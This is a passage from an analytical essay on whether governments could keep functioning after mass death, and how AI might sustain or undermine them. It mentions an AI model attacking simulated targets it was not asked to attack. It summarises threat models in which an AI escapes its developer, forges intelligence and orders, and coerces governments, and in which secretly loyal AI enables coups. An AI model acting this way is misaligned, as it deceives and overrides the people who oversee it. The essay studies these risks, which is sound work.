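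Albania's experiment has produced much less. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the rank of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use a government website, and promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that he also said he was not delegating final decisions to it. About a year later, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

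Prosecutors have put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case about rigged tenders, although nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to rig them. Albania has not yet automated a ministry, despite having an AI minister. The government's newer plan for central purchasing uses AI at every stage but leaves the decisions to people, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

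### Routine cases and difficult ones

Ordinary software has paid pensions for decades, so governments don't need AI for that. They need people mainly for cases that don't fit the rules, and mass death creates a great many of these.

Suppose Marenia normally has 80,000 deaths a year, and its clerks settle the estate of each person who dies. A plague then kills five million people in one winter, including half the clerks. At their usual pace, the surviving clerks would need 125 years to settle the estates. If software could settle 95 percent of them without help, the clerks would need a little over six years to settle the remaining 250,000, a delay from which a land registry could recover.

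Software can wrongly decide many cases in a short time. In the second half of the 2010s, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income over two-week periods, which gave false results for anyone with irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before lawyers, journalists and welfare recipients forced it to stop. If the country had lost most of its lawyers and journalists, the scheme might have continued for much longer.

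Even correct results are useless if nobody acts on them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field study of a system for finding tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the companies the system identified as fake did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear procedure for doing so. AI can therefore multiply the work of a functioning office but does much less for one that has stopped functioning.

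### Machines as taxpayers

Most evidence about AI and economic output concerns people who work faster with it. Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those using AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and did them better, but did worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reports that the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, uses more than 115 AI agents in personnel, finance, procurement and auditing, but the company's revenue still comes from oil, and people still run its wells.

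If machines could produce goods without workers, the cost of fixed functions would no longer limit how far a state's population could shrink. Marenia's fixed functions cost $4 billion a year, and its government could no longer pay for itself once about 83 percent of the population had died. If automated factories and farms kept producing $10 billion a year, a tenth of the economy before the disaster, and the government took 40 percent of it, that revenue would cover all the fixed functions. The survivors would have to pay only for their own schools and pensions, so the government would remain affordable at any death toll.

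But the factories would need customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product. A depopulated Marenia could export its goods if the rest of the world were healthy, but in a global catastrophe most foreign buyers would have died too. Its government could instead take food, fuel and spare parts directly from the factories, much as medieval rulers took grain. It would then need machines that make what the survivors lack, which may not be what the factories made before.

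### Running a power station and repairing one

Machines have run some physical systems unattended for a long time. Operators control many small hydroelectric plants remotely, and the Japanese company FANUC has a factory where robots build other robots for up to 30 days with no one present. But these sites are controlled environments, and engineers can reach them if needed. Bullock and colleagues warn that many AI models that excel in controlled conditions struggle with the variety of the real world.

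In 2025 the American company Figure tested humanoid robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded sheet-metal parts into a machine. Figure says they helped build more than 30,000 cars. But in 2026 no robot could reliably repair a burst water main by itself. A repair crew has to find the leak, dig without cutting a gas pipe, and improvise if the right valve is missing.

An automated system that looks unattended on a normal day can run short of staff in an emergency. In December 2025, a substation fire caused a blackout in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said the cars could cross such junctions but sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe, and that the outage had caused a surge in these requests.

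Partial automation could still help a great deal. In the earlier example, ten power stations each had 20 operators and needed any 8 of them to run. Suppose software reduces the number needed to 4. The table shows the chance that all ten stations run when each operator has a 50 percent chance of being available, independently of the others.

| Staffing at each station | Chance that all ten run |
|---|---|
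| 20 operators, 8 needed | 24 percent |
| 20 operators, 4 needed because software helps | 99 percent |
| 10 operators, 4 needed because software helps | 15 percent |
| 10 operators, 8 needed because the software has failed | About 0 |

Software makes the stations much safer if the company keeps all its operators. But a company that buys software to save money will probably cut staff, and with 10 operators per station the network is slightly more fragile than it was before automation. A government that wants automation as insurance against mass death would have to pay companies to keep and regularly train operators they don't normally need.

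### Police and soldiers

AI has spread faster in surveillance than in the use of force. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, cites a 2019 index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, in which at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance. Software can now do much of the monitoring that used to require large numbers of informants and analysts, but people still have to make the arrests.

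Armies have gone further in using machines. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured the surviving soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines from a distance, so the attack still needed soldiers but kept them out of danger. The US Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems. No government is known to have policed a town or held a province with machines alone.

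People disagree about whether machines could replace a lost population. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that rulers may come to need automated infrastructure more than a broad base of taxpayers. One reader replied that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government. On this view, no number of robots could protect a mine from a hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby.

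That reply is persuasive for a crowded country, but weaker after most of the population has died. If 90 percent of Marenians had died, a ruler with drones would face far fewer possible rebels, and could hold a few mines, farms and power stations without governing most of the survivors.

### Why states have needed their people

Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of independence from the population is dangerous even without a catastrophe. They argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted productive workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted willing soldiers. Even dictators have needed police officers, who could refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

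AI could weaken each of these ties. If companies with few employees produced most of a country's income, the government could fund itself by taxing their profits. Automated forces would fire on a crowd if ordered to. AI systems could draft and interpret laws that few people understood. Governments would have strong reasons to accept this, since rivals that automated faster would have cheaper administrations and stronger armies.

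Elections might continue throughout, but politicians would increasingly take advice from AI systems, and the state would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters. The UAE cabinet already has 32 AI assistants that analyse legislation and recommend decisions to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the human work that institutions rely on. People live comfortably but can't change much in the milder version, while in the extreme version they can no longer obtain land, energy or food.

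The history of mass mortality gives some reason to doubt that being needed by a ruler protects people. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them working, but not always to treat them well. Paraguay's president, López, badly needed his country's men, and he sent them to die in a war. The plague made workers scarce in both England and Egypt, but only English workers gained much from the scarcity.

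Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a government's need for people at least limits how long it can keep losing them. López had only a few hundred men left by the end, and with an automated army he could have gone on fighting. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point, that even terrible regimes have eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else. They vote, and their children care what happens to them. People without jobs might keep their influence in the same way, or live on shares in AI companies as many retired people live on investments. Both arrangements depend on courts and officials to enforce the claims of people with no other power. Pensioners today live among taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves,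 and it is unclear how long courts and officials would keep enforcing such claims if everyone lacked other power.

### What oil-funded states show

No country has yet automated away its need for workers, so the closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil or minerals for revenue. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people, because schools and hospitals will no longer increase their income. They compare this with the "resource curse", in which many resource-rich countries have slow growth and widespread poverty. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would treat a large rise in that share as a warning sign.

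Oil-funded states vary enormously, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

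Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who faced a serious challenge bought support with public services, while safer ones kept the money. Norway was different because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each resident.

Researchers also disagree about larger comparisons. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect after about 1980, once many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. On balance, this research suggests that resource income makes it easier for governments to neglect their citizens but does not make neglect inevitable. The UAE levies no personal income tax, yet it is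 spending heavily to make government services more convenient, which a simple version of the resource curse would not predict.

Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent the curse, but they doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones. This is their best argument, because oil never removed the need for soldiers and police. For the same reason, oil-funded states are not a proper test of the prediction. The comparison with oil is weaker on profits, because those from AI may be smaller and less secure. An oil field belongs to whoever controls the land, but the owner of an AI system has to keep spending to stay ahead of competitors.

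### Rule by a small group

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

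Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to her, and the army might then adopt them without knowing about that loyalty. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems might also use them to plan a coup or break into military networks. To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful AI so that no single group has sole access.

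The plotters would still need chips, electricity and technicians, and the people who supply these could refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* raises the same worry but acknowledges that autonomous forces would need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Rival companies and foreign governments would also have their own AI systems. Bullock and colleagues think AI could just as well weaken the state, by giving companies and private groups abilities that only governments once had. They call this outcome an "absent Leviathan", as opposed to a "despotic" one.

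A catastrophe would make a seizure of power easier in some ways. Many of the officials who might have refused an order would be dead, and survivors would be grateful to anyone who restored the water supply. But the catastrophe would also kill many of the technicians, so a small group would be in the strongest position if it had stockpiled parts and kept its engineers alive, as a well-prepared government or company might do for good reasons. The group would also have to trust its AI systems completely, which would make an AI takeover easier.

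### Help after a disaster, and less reason to prevent one

Machines that could keep a government running after mass deaths could also give it less reason to fear them. Before automation, the average Marenian pays the government $2,000 a year and receives $1,600 in services, so each death costs the treasury $400 a year. If revenue from machines covered the whole budget and Marenians paid nothing, each death would instead save the treasury $1,600 a year.

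Ministers would probably still want to prevent a disaster that left the budget intact, because they can catch the plague themselves, they have families, and most would be horrified by the deaths. Automation would matter most in ordinary decisions, such as whether to spend $6.6 billion on respirators for vital workers. Today a government can justify that purchase as protection for its own revenue and services. An automated government's only reason to buy them would be that people want to live. That should be reason enough, but it would have to compete with other demands.

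Automation also brings new ways to fail. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government systems, including postal and identity services. It also destroyed a shared drive where civil servants kept work files that had no other backup. Many systems took weeks to restore, even though South Korea had its full technical workforce and a ready supply of spare parts.

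Few governments could maintain such systems alone. FedAI, the UAE's new platform for AI agents, opened with 17 national and international partners, although the UAE describes it as "sovereign", according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the companies training the UAE government's staff, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Diella runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. If a small country lost half its people while the United States remained healthy, it could probably keep such services by relying on American companies, much as Niue relies on New Zealand's specialists.

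After a global catastrophe, a government would have to manage with the equipment it already had. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and its factories depend on machines and chemicals from several other countries. Servers typically last five or six years, or longer if technicians take parts from idle ones. Automation might therefore give a government a few years to train people, but it would not replace them permanently unless machines could also make chips and build power stations.

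### A government with almost no subjects

Suppose machines could do all that. A disease kills nearly everyone in Marenia, and 200 people survive in a mountain valley. Robots maintain the power stations and the data centre. Software collects tax from automated factories, renews trade licences, and pays pensions to people whose deaths nobody has recorded. Drones guard the border.

Marenia's state capacity is excellent by the usual definition, since the system carries out every standing policy across the whole territory, but nobody is choosing the policies. Germany's payments under Hitler's 1941 decree also outlasted the government that ordered them, but Germany still had a parliament that could have stopped them at any time and chose not to.

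Governing includes settling new disputes and deciding what to do when old rules stop making sense. Marenia's surviving laws are therefore not enough to give it a government, even though people everywhere obey laws written by the dead. If the 200 survivors can do this work, they have a government, and an exceptionally well-equipped one; otherwise, they live beside a machine that enforces the laws of a dead country. With no survivors, the system would be closer to an irrigation network than to a government, and Marenia would also lack the permanent population that a state is expected to have under international law.

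The survivors might have the legal right to change the system's orders but no means of doing so. The last member of parliament might not have the password, and the engineer who has it might work for a foreign supplier and have no authority to use it. Albania has run into a small version of this problem. It never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would have to answer for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the laws have become too complex for people to understand and the system treats human intervention as a security risk.

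A government could prepare by giving several officials digital keys and requiring a minimum number of keyholders to act together. If changing the system's orders took any 3 of 10 keyholders, and each had a 90 percent chance of dying in a disaster, there would be only a 7 percent chance that at least 3 would survive. With 50 keyholders, the chance would be 89 percent. But any 3 keyholders could also use the system to seize power, and there are 19,600 possible groups of 3 among 50 keyholders, compared with 120 among 10. Requiring more keys would make a conspiracy harder, but it would also make it more likely that too few keyholders survived to change the orders.

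## AI catastrophe scenarios measured against these limits

The AI systems that could help a government through a catastrophe could also help cause one. Experts generally worry that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can no longer influence the long-term future. It also warns that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not establish the steps after it. A government could fail long before any of these outcomes, and under permanent disempowerment it might never fail.

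The table applies the five variables to five scenarios. The entries are judgments, since none of these events has happened. The last column gives the need that would probably go unmet first.

| Scenario | Share killed | Speed | Who dies | What is destroyed | Rival for power | First need to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic made with AI help | A few percent to most people | Weeks to months | Anyone exposed, including vital workers | Little at first | The attacker, if its own people have protection | Labour |
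| AI-run attacks on power and communications | Very few at first; many if the outage lasts | Hours, then weeks | The sick, then people in cities | Data, control systems and some equipment | Perhaps an enemy state | Infrastructure |
| Nuclear war to which AI contributes | Under a tenth to nearly three quarters of Americans, in the 1979 estimates | Hours, then years of hunger | People in cities, including many officials | Cities, fuel and transport | The enemy, itself badly damaged | Infrastructure |
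| AI takeover that leaves governments in place | Possibly nobody | Months to decades | Possibly nobody | Possibly nothing | The AI systems | Command over force |
| Deliberate killing of nearly everyone | More than 99 percent | Months to years | Everyone within reach | Whatever the killers don't need | AI systems or the people directing them | Labour, then all the others |

### A pandemic made with AI help

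A disease made with AI help would harm a government much as a natural one would, by killing people while leaving buildings and power lines intact. England's government offices survived the loss of nearly half the population, but studies of essential workers suggest that a modern country could lose water and power after far fewer deaths, partly because frightened workers would stay home.

During the Black Death, England's enemies were dying too, but an attacker who deliberately released a pathogen could protect its own people in advance. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a robotics company that releases lethal pathogens during a conflict between such companies and governments. The company alone has a vaccine and tries to bargain with it, but negotiations fail and most of humanity dies within months.

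Protection from a disease could turn even a small group into a rival for power. Suppose Marenia has 50,000 soldiers and a vaccinated militia has 2,000. The army outnumbers the militia by 25 to 1 before the disease arrives. If soldiers die at the same rate as everyone else and the militia recruits no one, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1 when 90 percent of Marenians have died, and the two forces are equal at 96 percent.

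How much AI adds to this danger is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave biology questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 percent. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models scored far higher by late 2025 and were quickly catching up with experts in chemistry. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone would not make a model as useful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher.

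AI developers publish test results for their models in system cards. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the American company Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," meaning groups that already have money and skilled staff. It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In both cases, Anthropic was assessing its own product.

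The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Half could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have lowered the success rate, barely changed it or raised it a lot.

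This result is reassuring about novices in the summer of 2025, but much less so about 2026, because the models are now considerably more capable and nobody has published a similar trial with them. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested people without laboratory training, and a trained biologist might gain more from the same advice.

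The risk extends beyond chatbots to specialised AI tools for biology. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, surveyed more than 1,100 of these tools, examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Many of the riskiest are free for anyone to download, which helps both honest researchers and attackers.

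All of this evidence concerns whether someone could make a dangerous pathogen, not how many people it would kill. Even a successful attack might kill far fewer people than the Black Death.

### Attacks on power and communications

A cyberattack could cut off a government's electricity and telephones before anyone had died. Within days, the government might also be unable to pay its staff or send them orders.

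The few real cyberattacks on power grids have caused only brief outages. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, mostly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. The Ukrainian government kept working, as did the governments of Spain and Portugal during their accidental blackout in 2025.

AI might make such attacks more frequent. A simple formula shows why that matters:

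share of time with power = T / (T + R)

T is the average number of days the grid runs before the next successful attack, and R is the number of days engineers take to restore it. With one attack a month and a repair time of six hours, people have power 99 percent of the time. If AI systems find a new way in after every two days of service and repairs take three days, people have power only 40 percent of the time. An attack that destroys equipment raises R instead of lowering T. If repairs take 60 days and an attack succeeds after every 30 days of service, people have power only a third of the time.

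Both numbers depend on people. Engineers can lengthen T by fixing the weaknesses that attackers used, and they can shorten R if they have spare parts and can still run the equipment by hand. Running it by hand may be difficult for a company that has automated its control rooms and dismissed its older operators.

Estimates of how many people a long blackout would kill are very weak. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman cited a novel in which nine in ten Americans die within a year of losing electricity, and the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attacks said the figure was in the right range. People have repeated it since, but the figure came from the novel rather than a model. Deaths would certainly rise steeply if water pumps stopped for more than a few days, but a government with lorries and fuel could bring in some water, and many people would leave the cities.

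The evidence about AI's abilities is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology because researchers can test cyberattacks safely on simulated networks. AISI reports that models completed just over 10 percent of the cyber tasks it rates as apprentice level in early 2024, and half by late 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on the company's own scale.

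Later that month AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks on targets it had not been asked to attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

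AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and no real company was at risk. Breaking into a simulated supplier falls far short of keeping a national grid down for weeks while engineers try to restart it. The finding is still relevant to both paths Axios describes, because it concerns what a model can do and whether it stays within its instructions.

An attack on communications could also damage command by undermining trust in orders. If AI can imitate a minister's voice, a provincial police chief may stop trusting real orders as well as false ones. Marenia's government could fail to get its orders carried out even with every telephone working. Couriers and code words agreed in advance would help, though they are slow.

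### Nuclear war

AI would affect how a nuclear war started more than the damage the bombs did. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND examined how AI could lead to a major war. A state that gained a large advantage from AI might attack, or a rival might attack first to prevent it from gaining one. AI could make leaders expect fewer losses from war, or cause so much unrest at home that they looked for an enemy abroad. Military systems could act by accident, and decision-support tools could give leaders bad or aggressive advice.

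They concluded that none of these was likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and people still supervise the machines. This is a reasonable reading of history, but governments could remove that human supervision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system in his place might also have flagged the warning as doubtful, or it might have had no way to do so.

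In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, leaders try to look tough by programming their drone fleets to respond when a rival crosses certain lines. One small violation sets off a response that crosses another line, and the fighting spreads faster than anyone can stop it. The drones are still fighting after most of the people they were defending have died. These governments lose control of their weapons before they lose any infrastructure, whereas in a nuclear war they would usually lose infrastructure first.

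After a nuclear attack, the Cold War evidence would apply, and fuel, transport and communications would fail first. AI would probably do little to help the surviving officials, because its data centres and power supply would be targets too. A government that had replaced its clerks with software could therefore be worse off than the British government of the 1960s, which kept its records on paper.

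### A takeover that leaves governments in place

An AI takeover could leave every official in place. Parliament could keep meeting and judges could keep hearing cases even if AI systems controlled what ministers knew, which orders reached the army and which payments went through. Control would depend above all on who commanded the army and police. Ministers who could still send police to switch off a data centre would not yet have lost control.

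People have ruled a country through its existing government, though no AI system has. After Britain defeated the Egyptian army in 1882, Egypt kept its ruler, the khedive, and its ministers. Real power lay with Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, whose title was only agent and consul-general. In January 1884 the British foreign secretary told him that Egyptian ministers had to follow British advice on important matters or leave office, and Egypt's prime minister resigned. Britain did not formally declare a protectorate until 1914.

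Egypt's state capacity probably grew under this arrangement. British engineers repaired the barrage across the Nile north of Cairo, and the treasury went from near bankruptcy to a surplus, but these improvements gave Egyptians no say over who governed them. The comparison is limited because Britain had won a war and kept several thousand soldiers in the country. AI systems would need some equivalent, such as control of automated weapons or of information that officials could not check themselves.

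Gradual disempowerment could lead to a similar position without a conquest. In an extreme version told by Critch and Tsimerman, human politicians promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. Some countries later let AI systems vote and hold office. Robots become the main producers, consumers and voters, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have no money or votes that matter, and most of them starve.

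That government never breaks down. It could hold elections, enforce property rights and collect taxes while nearly all its human citizens died, although no disaster had struck it. The story is more useful as a warning about definitions than as a forecast. In it, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, which looks far too fast. The story also depends on voters giving up power at several points where they could refuse.

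### Killing nearly everyone

Extinction is the goal only in the last scenario. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tested whether AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count global catastrophes that left survivors.

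They examined three threats.

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
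- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. Industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could in principle leave none, if nobody noticed and stopped it.

The RAND study found two possible routes to extinction, both immensely difficult. AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and a way to keep operating after those people had died. For now, AI systems depend on vital workers as much as governments do. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) cites the study's point that AI's own infrastructure could shut down as people died.

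Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who studies nuclear war, agrees that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction. He told The Debrief that a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that might cause it.

Governments would fail long before this point. If 99.99 percent of Americans died, about 34,000 would remain, or roughly one person for every hundred square miles of land. The chance that at least one of the 18 officials in the presidential line of succession survived would be about 0.2 percent, if their risks were independent and the same as everyone else's.

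### The objection that control matters more than killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises such risks, criticised the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objecting that a very advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND considered. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 percent of the nine million people in the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The group argued that an AI could likewise take control first, then cause extinction at any speed and by any means.

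The Rotterdam figure leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers the invasion had already killed by its fifth day, when the Germans bombed the city. The Germans also threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Even a full count of the dead would be well under a tenth of 1 percent of the population, so the point holds.

The occupation that followed also supports the Observatory's view. The queen and cabinet escaped to London and remained the lawful government, while most civil servants kept working under a German commissioner. The Netherlands kept its legal existence, its leaders and its administration, but the leaders no longer directed the administration. High state capacity then made it easier for the occupiers to murder about 100,000 Jewish residents, because they used the country's excellent population registers to find them.

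One reader of the Observatory's article replied that loss of control doesn't make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, and that the critics had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately set out to study extinction. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order some people to make weapons or kill others, with no time limit.

RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard to achieve directly is useful, but a study that counts only extinction can't show how much danger AI poses to governments, or to the billions of people who could die while some survived. The Observatory is right that RAND's report was more worrying than Vermeer's summary. RAND took seriously the possibility that AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

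The critics' argument is weakest where it extends the Rotterdam example to AI. The Germans already had a large army inside the country, and the Dutch had seen what it could do. Nobody has shown how an AI system would become able to make a comparable threat.

### How governments fall in Clymer's story

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines how an AI system might acquire such a threat. He calls the story a nightmare rather than a prediction and says his guesses are probably wildly off. It is set mostly in 2026, and its events have not happened.

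In the story, an AI system called U3 secretly escapes its developer's control. It plants false intelligence that convinces the United States that China is about to invade Taiwan, and convinces China that the United States is about to strike its AI industry. It then forges an order that starts a war. Both governments are still working well at this point. They collect intelligence and command their forces, and the US government obtains votes in Congress, but both are acting on false information.

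Engineered diseases then spread around the world. Heads of state retreat to airtight shelters, and U3 offers them vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. About 20 percent of the world's population has died, and leaders expect the figure to reach 50 percent within two weeks. Russia's government checks the samples, finds that they work, and accepts. The United States and China refuse and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities, but their forces slowly run out of weapons because they can't find experts to repair and replace them.

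In this scenario, only 3 percent of humanity is alive by January 2027, and nations no longer exist. The AI, U3, relies on human recruits to rebuild industry until robots outnumber them in 2031. It then keeps the survivors in glass domes, where they are comfortable but powerless.

Russia loses control of its own affairs at a death toll well below England's in 1349, because its surviving government needs something that only its enemy can supply. The United States and China still control some of their missiles long after losing most of their capacity to feed people, much as British submarine crews would have controlled theirs under Cold War plans.

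In the story, governments fail and nations disappear because the survivors are starving in isolation while an organised enemy hunts them, not because there are too few of them. The surviving three percent of the world's population would be about 240 million people, including around ten million Americans, more than twice the US population in 1790.

One reader objected that so few people could not maintain the industries U3 needed. The objection is serious but not fatal, since U3 has stockpiled machinery and recruited workers in advance. The story does assume that U3 can prepare extensively without being detected and that very few accidents happen.

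### What might survive without governments

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, has examined whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems failing at once for more than six months. She counts effective governance among these systems, along with industrial food, water, power, transport and telecommunications.

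She considers three starting points.

| Initial loss | People left | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 percent | 800 million | Major damage and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

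In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

The experts Rodriguez consulted disagreed about whether losing half the population would cause a collapse. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, and several Princeton academics thought it likely, because modern supply systems have little slack. Most of the others thought critical systems might fail in some regions but not everywhere, and Rodriguez shares their optimism.

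If food, water, power and government all failed, she expects survivors to live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade, often fighting over them. After that, several tens of millions of people would survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. If 50 million of the four billion people who lived through the initial disaster survived, the failure of these systems would have killed the rest, nearly 99 percent. Keeping the systems working could save almost as many lives as the original disaster took.

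She has a simple argument against extinction. If survivors form n separate groups and each has a chance q of dying out, independently of the others, then:

P(extinction) = q^n

Suppose eight million people survive and every group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that all the groups die out is about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 45 percent with 80 groups of 100,000 and to 92 percent with eight groups of a million, although she finds it implausible that such large groups would be so fragile.

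The weak assumption is again that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 10 percent chance of one event that killed every group, such as a worldwide failure of harvests, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent no matter how many groups there were. An AI system that searched for survivors would make the groups even more likely to die together, so her analysis is a much better guide to accidents and wars than to deliberate extermination.

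Her work is also preliminary. She spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without food, water and power systems, and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. The historical evidence on such survival is mixed. Humans lived without modern systems for most of their existence, but well-equipped explorers such as the Franklin expedition died in parts of the Arctic where Inuit hunters lived comfortably. Between one and two billion people practise subsistence farming, so many survivors would already have skills that most city dwellers lack.

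A group of 10,000 survivors would be about as large as Tuvalu's population. It could settle disputes, store grain and organise guards, but it would have no outside country to send money and specialists, as Australia does for Tuvalu. Many such groups could have some form of government even if every national government had failed.

### Death tolls and control

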